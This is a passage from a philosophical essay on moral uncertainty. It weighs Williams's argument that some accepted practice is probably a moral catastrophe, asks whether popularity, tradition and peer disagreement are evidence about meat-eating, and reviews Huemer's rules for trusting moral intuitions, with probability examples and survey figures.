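It is also unclear how far values are converging. World Values Survey data from 76 countries show that national values moved further apart overall between 1981 and 2022, most sharply on whether homosexuality, divorce or euthanasia can be justified. The gap opened mainly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. The data don't weaken Huemer's best example, the abolition of slavery, because nobody is proposing to reverse it, but they are evidence against a general drift towards liberalism in recent decades.

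Even if Huemer is right, his argument does little to answer Williams's. Huemer himself says that moral progress is not finished. Since his reformers seldom see far beyond the norms they grew up with, the errors that last longest should be those whose correction would depart most from what people already believe, and some of those could be very grave. If Cofnas is right instead, victims who can't organise are likely to wait longest for relief. As a complication, he notes Buchanan and Powell's point that concern for animals has grown in much of the world even though animals can't protest. So far that concern has not come close to ending industrial farming. Recent progress is therefore a fairly good reason to expect fewer wrongs of the kinds reformers have already fought, but a weak reason to think that no others are left.

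### The argument from the number of ways to go wrong

Williams's other argument doesn't depend on history. He asks readers to imagine that all their favourite political causes have triumphed, and then to count the ways society could still be catastrophically wrong. It could be mistaken about who has moral standing, what harms people, how to respond to injustice, whose suffering it must relieve, or what it owes to future generations. It could also be wrong about something nobody has thought of.

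In most of these areas, we could err in either direction. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States tolerated about a million killings a year for decades. If they have no moral significance, about a million women a year have accepted life-changing burdens after accidental pregnancies, partly because their culture taught them to. Even if animals matter very little, killing them may be gravely wrong because of the numbers involved. Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human being, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people a year.

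Williams then supposes that someone is 95% confident, for each of 15 practices, that it is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 possible errors are independent, her confidence that none of the practices is a catastrophe should be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. She should therefore be about 54% confident that at least one of them is. So she can approve of every practice on the list and still think she is probably badly wrong about at least one.

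Errors are independent if learning that one practice is wrong wouldn't change the probability that the others are. Moral errors often aren't independent. Someone who became convinced that any creature's pain matters would probably change her mind about farms, fishing and laboratories all at once. If either all 15 practices were catastrophes or none were, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be only 5%. If at most one could be a catastrophe, the chances would add up to 75% (15 × 5%). Every other pattern gives a figure between these two.

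| Relation between the 15 possible errors | Chance of at least one catastrophe at 95% confidence in each practice | At 99% confidence in each |
|---|---|---|
| They stand or fall together | 5% | 1% |
| They are independent | 54% | 14% |
| They exclude one another | 75% | 15% |

Williams uses an example of 15 practices, each with a 95% chance of not being a catastrophe. He considers it very conservative, partly because some errors exclude each other. For instance, a society can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But such pairs hardly change the result. With seven of them and one further practice, all otherwise independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 53.7% to 54.6%. It would reach 75% only if every error excluded every other, but a country could be wrong about both its prisons and its farms.

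A doubt that applies to every practice at once makes more difference. Williams concedes that his argument fails if moral catastrophes are impossible, for instance because there are no moral truths for a society to get wrong. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that catastrophes are impossible, but still gives each practice a 5% chance of being one. Then, if catastrophes are possible, each practice must have a 10% chance of being one. The chance that at least one of 15 practices is a catastrophe would then be 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, and halving this to account for the doubt gives about 40%. So even someone who thinks it as likely as not that there are no moral truths would have to take the possibility of a catastrophe seriously.

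With fifteen practices, each having a 5% chance of being a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.75, whether or not the errors are connected. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 54%. If the practices are either all catastrophes or all not, there is a 5% chance of fifteen catastrophes at once, which is hardly more comforting.

### Whether the list is padded

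Williams's figure depends on which practices he lists. He mentions that more than 800,000 American couples a year break a solemn promise by divorcing, which might be catastrophic if keeping faith mattered as much as not harming people. In a footnote, he imagines that each human brain contains two minds, one of which gives the other orders, so that the United States has 300 million unnoticed slaves. Few people would give either idea a 5% chance. With 99% confidence that each of 15 independent practices is not catastrophic, the chance that at least one is catastrophic is about 14%. With 99.9% confidence, it is about 1.5%. Even odds would require 69 practices at 99% confidence and nearly 700 at 99.9%.

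People are also bad at assigning small probabilities to items on a list. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) found that people judge the same event more probable when its description spells out the possibilities it covers, though later experiments have sometimes found the opposite when those possibilities were untypical. So a person might put the overall chance of any moral catastrophe at 10%, then give 5% to each of fifteen examples when asked about them one by one. If the errors are roughly independent, her answers contradict each other, but the arithmetic doesn't settle which one she should change. To keep the 10%, she would need to be about 99.3% confident that each practice is not gravely wrong.

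She may well be that confident about divorce. Such confidence is harder to justify about a practice that thoughtful people have condemned with arguments she can't answer. The conclusion also doesn't depend on a long list. If three independent practices each have a 20% chance of being gravely wrong, the chance that at least one is gravely wrong is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, which is nearly as high as for fifteen practices at 5% each. Someone might easily have doubts that large about industrial farming, about leaving more than a billion people in desperate poverty, and about the American prison population, which Williams estimates would be at least 1.5 million smaller if the United States imprisoned people at the rate of Britain, Canada or Mexico.

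The charge of padding does show that this argument only adds up doubts a person already has and gives her no new evidence against any of the practices. If those doubts are all tiny, their total is tiny too, and she would have to look to history or to particular moral arguments for a reason to doubt the practices more.

### Whether an innocent mistake can be a wrong

Some philosophers would accept that an accepted practice might do terrible harm but deny that people who innocently take part in it do wrong. Williams reads Michael Zimmerman as defending such a view, on which no one deserves moral condemnation for failing to meet an obligation they could not have discovered from the available information. If that is right, a practice might do great harm without being a moral catastrophe, because there would be no wrongdoing for anyone to share responsibility for.

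Williams answers with the case of a sincere Nazi whose experiences had led him to believe that his actions would improve the human condition. His sincerity might reduce the punishment he deserved, but Williams feels that his life would still have been a spectacular moral failure. Nearly everyone will agree, but Zimmerman's view need not excuse the Nazi, because he had plenty of evidence that his victims had done nothing to deserve death. A fisherman would be a harder case. Suppose it is wrong to kill self-aware animals needlessly, his nets kill dolphins, and nobody has yet discovered that dolphins are self-aware. Many people would hesitate to call him a wrongdoer.

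But the dolphins die whether or not the fisherman is to blame. Williams himself distinguishes the moral catastrophe that befalls perpetrators from the material catastrophe their victims suffer, and an excuse removes only the first. Even if the fisherman is innocent, there is still good reason for someone to tell him about the dolphins. Once someone does, he can no longer plead that he had no way of knowing. Similarly, ignorance is a poor excuse for a meat eater who has heard the argument from pain, though it may excuse her great-grandparents.

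### From some practice to this one

It can be very likely that some accepted practice is gravely wrong even if each particular practice is probably fine. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, one ticket is certain to win, but any given ticket will probably lose. Pointing out that every society has had blind spots therefore does little to show that a particular practice is wrong.

Suppose again that someone gives each of 15 independent practices a 5% chance of being a catastrophe. Williams's list argument can't raise any of these figures, because she used them to calculate the 54% chance that at least one practice is a catastrophe. His argument from other societies can raise them, since it is separate evidence. If it made her certain that at least one of the 15 was a catastrophe, the probability for each would rise to 0.05 ÷ 0.537, or about 9.3%. If it made her only 90% sure, the probability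 for each would rise to about 8.4%.

Even that is generous, because the catastrophe may not be on her list. Suppose there are 15 more practices, equally doubtful, that she hasn't considered. If she is 90% sure that at least one of the 30 is a catastrophe, the probability of each is about 5.7%, barely more than the 5% she started with. The same evidence also raises the probability of opposite conclusions by the same amount. For example, it makes it slightly more likely that abortion is a catastrophe and slightly more likely that discouraging abortion is one.

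To raise her credence much further, she needs evidence about the practice itself, such as a resemblance to past catastrophes. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* quotes MacAskill and colleagues, who write that common-sense views about which groups deserved moral concern helped to make slavery and the Holocaust possible. Suppose that practices whose victims most people give little moral weight are three times as common among catastrophes as among acceptable practices. Learning that a practice is of this kind would then raise its odds of being a catastrophe from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14%.

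The factor of three is invented, and it is easy to claim that a practice resembles slavery. Vegetarians can make the comparison on behalf of animals, and opponents of abortion can make it on behalf of fetuses. The French petitioners of 1977 also presented themselves as defending people whose wishes the law ignored. A resemblance to slavery doesn't show whether a practice really has victims or whether the proposed change would help them.

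The history of accepted wrongs matters most to someone who rejects an unpopular conclusion because too many decent people would have to be wrong. The meat eater, for example, might give the case against meat a credence of 0.001 only because she can't believe that her parents, her friends and nearly everyone she admires have taken part in a grave wrong. But decent people have often taken part in grave wrongs. Without that reason for doubt, she has to judge the conclusion on the argument for it, and she has already failed to find a premise she can reject.

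## Is the popularity of a moral view evidence for it?

The meat eater may accept that decent people often take part in grave wrongs and still doubt that so many of them could be mistaken. If each of them has some ability to tell right from wrong, their agreement is evidence for their view, just as agreement among many witnesses is evidence for their account. One person with a clever argument seems more likely to be mistaken than everyone else.

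### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, made this thought precise in 1785. In his jury theorem, a group votes on a question with two possible answers. The members judge independently, and each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

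If 1,001 people are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least 501 people are. On average about 511 are right, and that number typically varies by about 16 either way, so it falls below 501 only about a quarter of the time. But if each person is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right only about 26% of the time.

| Number of independent voters | Chance that the majority is right if each voter is right 51% of the time | If each is right 49% of the time |
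|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

So the theorem favours the majority only on questions where ordinary people do better than chance. In *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, Killoren (2010) imagines two men who want only to do what is right. Jeb considers the facts and goes by what seems right to him, while Matt flips a coin. Killoren looks for good reasons to think Jeb does no better than Matt, but doesn't try to prove that Jeb does better. People presumably do much better than a coin flip on whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, but whole societies have done far worse than one on whether it is wrong to enslave foreigners.

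Moral majorities are also often too large to fit the theorem's assumptions. Only 4% of the Americans in Pew's survey called eating meat wrong. If 1,001 people judged independently and each had a 51% chance of being right, a split of 961 to 40 would essentially never happen. Something must be pushing nearly everyone towards the same answer. It could be that eating meat is permissible and anyone who thinks about it can easily see that. It could also be an influence that would produce the same agreement even if eating meat were wrong, such as growing up with meat at every family dinner.

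### The argument from tradition

Edmund Burke's and Friedrich Hayek's defenses of custom don't require people to judge independently, or even to judge well. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke wrote that each person's own stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on the "general bank and capital of nations and of ages". Hayek, a twentieth-century economist, argued that this shared stock builds up as groups try out different rules, mostly without understanding them, and the groups with useful rules grow and displace or absorb the others.

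The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, then leave part of it to stand for two days before baking it. Boiling alone would remove the bitterness and prevent any immediate illness, so a sceptical cook might drop the other steps and save hours of work. The remaining cyanide would slowly poison her family over years, and she would probably never connect the illness with the recipe. Rules about keeping promises and dealing honestly with strangers may likewise do good that nobody who follows them could explain. A reformer who abandons a rule because she can't see the point of it therefore risks causing harm that she never traces back to the change.

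But survival tests only whether a custom sustains the group that practises it. The Tukanoans who prepare the manioc also eat it, so a bad recipe harms the people who could change it. Slavery, by contrast, harmed people who had no say in whether it continued, and it lasted for thousands of years in some very successful societies. Hayek conceded in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) that survival doesn't make a tradition good, any more than it makes cockroaches good. Burke didn't think age alone justified slavery either, and in about 1780 he drafted a plan to regulate it and gradually free the slaves.

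Tradition supports industrial farming even less than it supports meat-eating. People have always eaten meat, but sheds holding tens of thousands of hens date only from the twentieth century, so people have had little time to learn from experience with them. The hens also have no say in the practice. The Jains of India have a much older tradition of not eating animals, which they have kept for more than two thousand years.

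Customs deserve more weight when they restrain the people who have the power to change them. A rule against sex with children restrains adults, who make the rules, to protect children. The interests of the powerful explain the survival of slavery much better than they explain the survival of such a rule.

### Copying and shared upbringing

A thousand people who agree may provide no more evidence than a handful. Suppose the 1,001 voters live in seven villages of 143 people, and everyone adopts the village elder's opinion. If each elder is right 51% of the time, the majority's chance of being right drops from 74% to about 52%.

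Shared upbringing can make popularity even weaker evidence, although people aren't copying each other. Suppose that a society's schools teach people well about half of all moral questions and mislead them about the other half. If each person is right 60% of the time on the first half and 42% on the second, the average person is right 51% of the time overall. But the majority view among 1,001 people will almost always be right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right only half the time. That is slightly worse than the average person, and polling another million people from the same schools wouldn't improve it.

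The opinions of strangers can change a person's moral judgment. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are at fault in a quarrel. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of the forum's users agreed with them, but not those users' reasons. In that group, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning the participant switched sides or lost confidence, compared with 5.3% in a control group. The group's confidence also rose in 25.9% of the cases where it had room to rise, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

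It may have been reasonable for these participants to treat the forum's verdict as evidence, but someone who later counted their opinions as further support for the forum would be counting the forum twice. *Six Roles for Inclination* suggests a partial remedy. It describes a person who comes to believe that the experts are probably right, although her original judgment still seems right to her. Her inclination gives information about what she would think by herself, which her considered belief hides, so a group can become more accurate by paying attention to inclinations. A poll that asked people how a practice struck them before they knew what others thought would therefore be more informative than an ordinary poll. Few people could answer such a question about eating meat, because they started as infants.

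A mistake that spreads by copying can still be corrected. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt reanalysed experiments in which information about other people's choices had at first heavily favoured worse options, and found that the better options gained popularity in every experiment. But this correction requires people who can tell that the popular option is worse. A diner can find out by eating a chicken whether it is badly cooked, but not whether it was wrong to kill it.

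### Who gains from the belief

The philosopher Dan Moller thinks people make too little use of popularity as evidence, at least when they are buying and selling. *The Epistemology of Popularity and Incentives* (2013), as summarised on PhilPeople's *Dan Moller* page, defends the principles that popularity is a sign of quality and that a person's incentives are a sign of how well they will serve you. Moller describes ways each can mislead, but argues that it is a mistake to neglect them. In *Governing Least* (2019), he says popularity is especially informative when a business has it despite a marked disadvantage. If a business in a dangerous neighbourhood is always full, it is probably very good. Customers should also consider whether a business can take them for granted. A restaurant next to a famous monument can fill its tables with tourists who will never come back, so its crowds are weak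 evidence that the food is good.

Both principles also apply to moral beliefs. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson estimated that about 300,000 Britons gave up slave-grown sugar in the 1790s. They had little to gain from thinking slavery wrong, so it is fairly likely that something about slavery had convinced them. The planters' belief that slavery was right was more like the restaurant by the monument, since they would probably have held it whether or not it was true.

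Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 95% chance that most people would accept meat-eating if it were permissible, and an 80% chance even if it were wrong, because they enjoy it and grew up with it. Its popularity then multiplies the odds that it is permissible by 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.2. Someone with a credence of 50% should raise it to only 54%. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that most people would accept a duty to return a lost wallet full of cash if the duty were real, but only a 20% chance if it weren't, because returning a wallet is a nuisance. The popularity of this view multiplies the odds that the duty is real by four, which raises a credence of 50% to 80%.

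In *Harnessing Moral Psychology to Reduce Meat Consumption*, May and Kumar (2022) review the evidence on whether people's interests affect their beliefs about meat. They begin with a question from the philosopher James Rachels: if the argument against eating meat is so simple, why doesn't everyone accept it? Some people accept it but lack the willpower to change. May and Kumar argue that many others remain unconvinced, partly because of motivated reasoning, in which people's desires influence what evidence they look for and how harshly they judge it.

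Most of the studies they cite support the same conclusion. People in several countries attributed weaker mental capacities to animals when researchers raised moral worries about meat. In another study, participants believed more strongly that humans have superior moral status after encountering ethical reasons for vegetarianism than after encountering health reasons. In a third, students who had just eaten beef jerky thought cows deserved slightly less moral consideration than students who had eaten cashews did. About three quarters of Americans say they usually buy products from humanely treated animals, which is hard to reconcile with factory farms supplying the vast majority of meat.

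May and Kumar's other explanation is social proof, the psychologist Robert Cialdini's term for taking what other people think is correct as a sign of what is correct. In an experiment at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, one sign said that many past visitors had taken petrified wood, and another asked visitors not to take any. Theft was eight times higher with the first sign. At three conferences in Denmark, few people chose a vegetarian lunch when the registration form offered meat by default, but most accepted one when it was the default. May and Kumar think people inferred from the default what their colleagues would be eating, although laziness may also have played a part. American students often justify eating meat by saying that it is normal. To the extent that people believe eating meat is permissible because everyone else believes it, the number of people who believe it is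 not additional evidence.

These findings make the majority's opinion about meat less informative, but they don't show that it is false. The jerky had only a slight effect, and wanting a conclusion to be true can even improve someone's reasoning. As May and Kumar point out, a defendant's mother may follow up leads that jurors who want to go home would ignore. People who love their pets may notice facts about pigs that others would rather not think about.

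Vegetarians also have motives that can shape their beliefs. In *Suspiciously convenient belief*, Levy (2020) observes that each side of a controversial moral issue thinks its own recommendations would have much better consequences than its opponents' would, even by standards both sides share. He argues that these assessments deserve less trust because people's motives shape them. A vegetarian who thinks killing animals is wrong and is also sure that giving up meat would make everyone healthier and cost farmers nothing should ask whether motives shaped those predictions. The same applies to a meat eater who is sure that giving up meat would make people less healthy and hurt farmers.

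### Disagreement between equals

The meat eater might discount the crowd for these reasons and still be troubled by one vegetarian friend, if the friend is as intelligent and careful as she is and has read the same books. Philosophers call such a person an epistemic peer, roughly someone as likely as oneself to answer a given kind of question correctly. David Christensen's standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. It would be odd for either to stay confident just because the answer was her own. On the equal-weight view, a person should give a peer's opinion as much weight as her own.

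Klenk, in *Change in Moral View*, treats news of a disagreement as higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has handled the rest of her evidence. For example, Watson concludes from a bloody knife that the butler is the murderer, and then Holmes tells him that he has reasoned badly. Conciliatory views, which include the equal-weight view, require Watson to become less confident, while steadfast views allow him to keep his confidence. Thomas Kelly proposes a compromise in which the right response depends on all of Watson's evidence, including how strongly the knife actually supports his conclusion, so if Watson reasoned well, that still counts in his conclusion's favour.

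The equal-weight view seems to make it hard to be confident about any controversial moral question. Sarah McGrath considers Ann, a conservative who thinks abortion is usually abhorrent, and Beth, a liberal who thinks it is usually permissible. Adam Elga, who defends the equal-weight view, thinks Ann need not regard Beth as a peer, because they disagree about so many related matters. McGrath replies that the two women agree about far more, including the wrongness of slavery, of lying and of hurting people for fun. That gives Ann good reason to think Beth is about as likely as she is to get the hard questions right.

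Killoren notes that Ann has other peers besides Beth. If nine of them share Ann's view, giving everyone equal weight shouldn't make her agnostic, since that would treat Beth's opinion as ten times as important as anyone else's. But the result then depends on how many people hold each view, and Killoren uses slavery to show that the majority could be badly wrong. Suppose that most people in history found slavery acceptable, and that they were no worse at moral judgment in general than people are now. Anyone who gave everyone's intuitions equal weight would have to conclude that slavery is probably permissible.

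Killoren doubts that such a majority existed, but he doesn't want the wrongness of slavery to depend on a count of past opinions. He is highly confident that slavery is wrong and thinks his confidence is justified, so he rejects the equal-weight view. He also suggests that evolutionary explanations of moral intuitions, which philosophers usually use to discredit those intuitions, may help to answer the argument from disagreement. The origin of opinions certainly affects how one should count them. If a Roman senator, his sons and all his neighbours found slavery natural because slaves had waited on them since birth, their agreement counts for little more than one opinion.

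Disagreement can also lower the majority's confidence. Suppose that 20 friends regard each other as peers. Nineteen have a credence of 5% that eating meat is gravely wrong, and one has a credence of 90%. A simple way to apply the equal-weight view is for all of them to adopt the average, which is 9.25%. This nearly doubles the majority's credence, though the dissenter's falls much further. If the nineteen hold their view only because they had the same upbringing, and so count as one opinion, the average is 47.5%.

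The two sides also learn different amounts from finding out that they disagree. Most vegetarians in the United States grew up eating meat among people who saw nothing wrong with it, and they could take that into account when they changed their minds. A meat eater who has never met a thoughtful opponent of meat gets new evidence when she meets one. It may not be strong evidence, though, because a country of 340 million people contains intelligent defenders of almost any conclusion. It would be more useful to know what share of people reject meat-eating after studying the arguments.

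### What philosophers believe

Professional philosophers are an obvious group to ask. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 1,785 philosophers for their views on a hundred questions. One was whether it is permissible to eat animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances. The survey found that 48% accepted or leaned towards the view that both are permissible, 27% that only products such as eggs and milk are, and 18% that neither is. So about 45% objected to eating meat, more than ten times the share among American adults.

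Philosophers also differ from the American public on other contested practices, though the questions aren't quite the same.

| Practice | Philosophers (PhilPapers, 2020) | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Eating meat | 48% permissible, 45% not | 4% call it morally wrong (Pew) |
| Capital punishment | 18% permissible, 75% not | Just over half favour it for murder (Gallup) |
| Abortion in the first three months | 82% permissible, 13% not | About half call abortion morally acceptable (Gallup) |

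Philosophers side with common opinion on some questions. In the survey, 56% would not push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people, while 22% would.

Education alone doesn't explain the gap over meat either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed professors at American universities and found that 60% of ethicists considered it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal. Their behaviour makes their opinion more informative. Like the business in the dangerous neighbourhood, the belief that eating meat is wrong has attracted these people despite a disadvantage, because holding it means disapproving of what they eat themselves.

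Still, the 1,785 philosophers' judgments are far from independent. Many of them read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* as students, and people who already worry about animals may be more likely to take up ethics. In *Abortion and moral risk*, Moller (2011) recalls presenting a paper about the risk of acting wrongly. Audiences were consistently more hostile when his main example was abortion than when it was vegetarianism. He thought this might reflect a lack of cognitive diversity in philosophy departments. If so, the 82% agreement among philosophers about abortion is weaker evidence than it appears. Experiments have also found that the order in which philosophers read cases can affect their judgments about them.

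In a randomised study described by May and Kumar, researchers at the University of California, Riverside assigned students in introductory philosophy classes to study either Rachels's argument for vegetarianism or an argument for giving to charity. Those who studied the argument for vegetarianism bought slightly less meat in the dining hall over the following weeks. The argument therefore has some influence on people who didn't choose to study it, but the effect was much too small to account for the difference between philosophers and everyone else.

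Frances argues in *Is it Rational to Reject Expert Consensus?* that it is often irrational for philosophers to believe something when they know that most of the relevant specialists disagree. If that is right, and if philosophers count as specialists on punishment, a supporter of the death penalty has a good reason to become less confident. The experts have no consensus on eating meat, so a meat eater can't settle the question by deferring to them. But if she keeps her credence that eating meat is wrong at 0.001, she must be almost certain that nearly half of them have made a mistake she can't yet identify.

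## Which moral intuitions deserve trust?

The meat eater can't settle her question by deferring to the majority or to philosophers, so she has to judge it partly by her own intuitions. One is that an ordinary family dinner can't be gravely wrong. Another is that it is wrong to cause an animal great pain for a small pleasure. These intuitions support opposite answers, and she would like to know whether either is good evidence.

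### Why arguments need intuitions

Arguments for unpopular conclusions start from intuitions too, so people who defend those conclusions have reason not to dismiss intuitions altogether. In 1972 Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries ought to give far more to famine relief than they do. Elizabeth Harman points out in *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) that his argument relies on a claim about a particular case, that a man who passes a drowning child ought to save the child even if he muddies his suit. Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion also depends on a case. She asks you to imagine waking up to find that strangers have connected a sick violinist to your kidneys, and claims that you may disconnect him even though he will die. Most people who accept the vegetarian's premise about causing animals needless pain also do so because it seems true to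 them.

Methods in ethics depend on intuitions, just as individual arguments do. In reflective equilibrium, the method John Rawls made famous, a person adjusts her principles and her judgments about cases until they fit together, so she needs some judgments to start with. Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being, reject many common judgments about cases, but they still rely on the intuitions that suffering is bad and that one person's good matters as much as another's.

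Killoren argues that if moral intuition were no better than tossing a coin, and people had no other source of moral information, reasoning from moral principles would be no better either. So if the meat eater threw out all her intuitions, she would lose both her objection to vegetarianism and the argument for it.

### Four sources of distortion

Huemer thinks people should work out which intuitions are likely to be wrong, and he begins with four reasons sceptics give for distrusting them.

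One reason to doubt moral intuitions is that they conflict. Most people think it seriously wrong to leave a child to drown in a pond, but not seriously wrong to refuse to give to famine relief. They also think it makes no moral difference how conspicuous someone's suffering is. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that only conspicuousness explains why people judge the two cases differently. If they are right, at least one of the three intuitions must be false. Singer and Unger reject the intuition that refusing to give isn't seriously wrong. A sceptic can reply that this isn't obviously the most plausible solution, since it makes keeping most of one's money comparable to murder.

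Cultural influence is another reason to doubt many moral intuitions. Most people in the West find slavery, infanticide and polygamy clearly wrong, but many societies have practised them. One catalogue lists 1,045 societies with at least occasional polygamy and 186 that were exclusively monogamous. If people's intuitions depend so heavily on where they were born, most of those intuitions probably have little to do with moral truth.

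Evolution is a third source of distortion. People tend to think that they owe much more to their own children than to other people's, that human beings matter far more than other animals, and that incest is wrong even between consenting adults. Natural selection would predictably favour creatures that believed these claims, but it is hard to explain why the claims would be true. One objection is that eyesight also evolved, and we don't distrust it for that reason. Huemer replies that seeing tigers helped our ancestors because there were tigers. Feeling obliged to feed one's children, by contrast, helps to pass on one's genes whether or not the obligation exists.

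Finally, interests and emotions can distort intuitions. For example, people who decide that animals' interests matter may have to give up some favourite foods, which gives them a motive to decide otherwise. Courts keep a defendant's relatives and enemies off the jury, even though some of them would judge fairly, because the risk of bias is too great. The sceptic thinks people should be equally wary of their own intuitions when they have something to lose or feel strongly about the question.

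Sharon Street turned the evolutionary point into a general challenge to moral realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). If natural selection shaped human values without regard to any independent moral truth, a match between our values and that truth would be a remarkable coincidence. A realist could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths. Street replies that we can explain our values better without appealing to moral truths, because parents who valued their children's survival left more descendants. She doesn't think reflection solves the realist's problem either, because people can only assess some value judgments by relying on others. She compares this to sorting "contaminated materials with contaminated tools". She concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes.

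### The licence plate

Huemer answers Street with the example of a robbery in which six witnesses saw the getaway car. A detective interviews them separately. Two give its licence number as X78 41A, and the other four give four different numbers. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can still be confident that the two who agree are right. If all six were guessing at random, the chance that two would pick the same wrong number would be about one in 145 million. Likewise, even if only a third of our moral intuitions were accurate, those might fit together while the others, each wrong in its own way, did not.

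Agreement among a person's moral intuitions is weaker evidence than agreement among a detective's witnesses about a licence number. There are more than two billion possible licence numbers, so mistaken witnesses would rarely agree, but a practice is either permissible or wrong, so people who are mistaken about it will often agree. The detective also kept the witnesses apart, whereas a person's intuitions all come from the same upbringing and ancestors. A slaveholder's intuitions about rank, obedience and property might have fitted together very well. Coherence is much better evidence when the intuitions come from different sources.

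### What an undercut intuition is worth

Huemer's other answer to Street is that people can criticise an intuition without relying on other moral intuitions. He uses a distinction between two kinds of defeater, or reason to give up an otherwise justified belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt one's grounds for it. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, gives the example of discovering that someone has doctored the evidence for a hypothesis. The hypothesis may still be true, but that evidence no longer supports it. History, biology and psychology can supply undercutting defeaters for moral intuitions.

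Suppose a woman thinks a practice is equally likely to be wrong or permissible. She then considers it carefully, and it seems wrong. Suppose also that there was an 80% chance it would seem wrong to her if it were wrong, and a 20% chance if it were permissible. Her intuition is then four times as likely if the practice is wrong, so her credence that it is wrong should rise from 50% to 80%.

Now suppose she learns that nearly everyone with her upbringing has this intuition. There was a 90% chance that she would have it if the practice were wrong, and an 80% chance even if it were permissible. The intuition therefore multiplies the odds by only 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125, and her credence should rise from 50% to 53%. It would take 12 independent intuitions of this quality to bring her to 80%. If her upbringing made the intuition equally likely either way, she should stay at 50%. Undercutting can't take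 her below 50%, because it gives her no reason to think the practice permissible. People overlook this when they treat "you only think that because of how you were raised" as proof of the opposite view.

It would be more informative if the practice didn't seem wrong to her despite her upbringing. On the same figures, there was a 10% chance of this if the practice were wrong and a 20% chance if it were permissible, so her credence that it is wrong should fall to 33%. An intuition that goes against someone's upbringing is therefore usually better evidence than one that agrees with it. A planter's daughter to whom slavery seemed wrong had better evidence than her brothers, to whom it seemed fine. (Rebellious intuitions can have bad causes too, such as resentment of one's parents.)

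### Huemer's rules

Huemer proposes four rules for deciding which intuitions to rely on:

1. Look for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and don't put great weight on any single one.
2. Set aside intuitions that few people share, that are specific to one's own culture, or that favour one's own society's practices over those of others.
3. Distrust intuitions in favour of behaviour that would have helped people to reproduce, particularly if they clash with other intuitions.
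4. Distrust intuitions that favour oneself.

The meat eater's intuition about family dinners does badly on these rules because it favours her society's customs and her own interests. Her intuition that it is wrong to hurt an animal for a small pleasure does better, since accepting it would mean giving something up. But if that intuition is strong when she thinks of lambs and weak when she thinks of eels, some of it probably comes from how appealing the animals look.

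The second rule can also exclude correct intuitions. In 1688 few white colonists shared the Germantown Quakers' feeling that slavery was wrong. Huemer's rules would have required the Quakers to set that feeling aside and argue from something more widely accepted, and they did argue mainly from the golden rule. But a person who followed Huemer's rules would wrongly discard a correct intuition if few people shared it and no common principle supported it.

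Huemer's main example of someone who already reasons this way is Singer, in his discussion of infanticide. Singer argued that abortion is permissible because a fetus lacks a right to life, and he accepted that by the same criteria a newborn lacks one too. Most people think this shows that he has made a mistake. Singer gave three reasons to distrust their reaction: evolution gave people an instinct to protect babies; babies are small, helpless and sometimes cute, which stirs the emotions; and other societies have accepted the killing of deformed infants, as did Plato, Aristotle and Seneca, so the present horror of it may be a product of one culture. Huemer concludes that a conflict with the intuition against infanticide isn't a strong reason to reject an otherwise acceptable theory.

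Singer's three reasons are undercutting defeaters, meaning that they give grounds for distrusting the intuition that infanticide is wrong but are not evidence that it is permissible. They also apply to the opposite intuition. Greek and Roman parents who left a disabled baby to die avoided the cost of raising it, which gave them a motive for thinking the practice acceptable, and the baby could not object. Evolution doesn't completely discredit the intuition that infanticide is wrong either, because we would expect natural selection to make people protective of babies even if babies do have a right to life. The question therefore depends mostly on the strength of Singer's argument about the right to life, which itself relies on intuitions.

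### General principles and particular cases

Some philosophers have defended infanticide using the principle that a being has a right to something only if it can desire it. Huemer thinks intuitions about such abstract principles are less prone to bias than intuitions about particular cases, because the principles arouse less emotion, evolution is unlikely to have given people instincts about them, and most cultures have no clear position on them. He least trusts intuitions about moderately general rules, such as "adultery is wrong", because culture and emotion can distort intuitions about rules that specific, and the rules are still general enough to have exceptions nobody has thought of.

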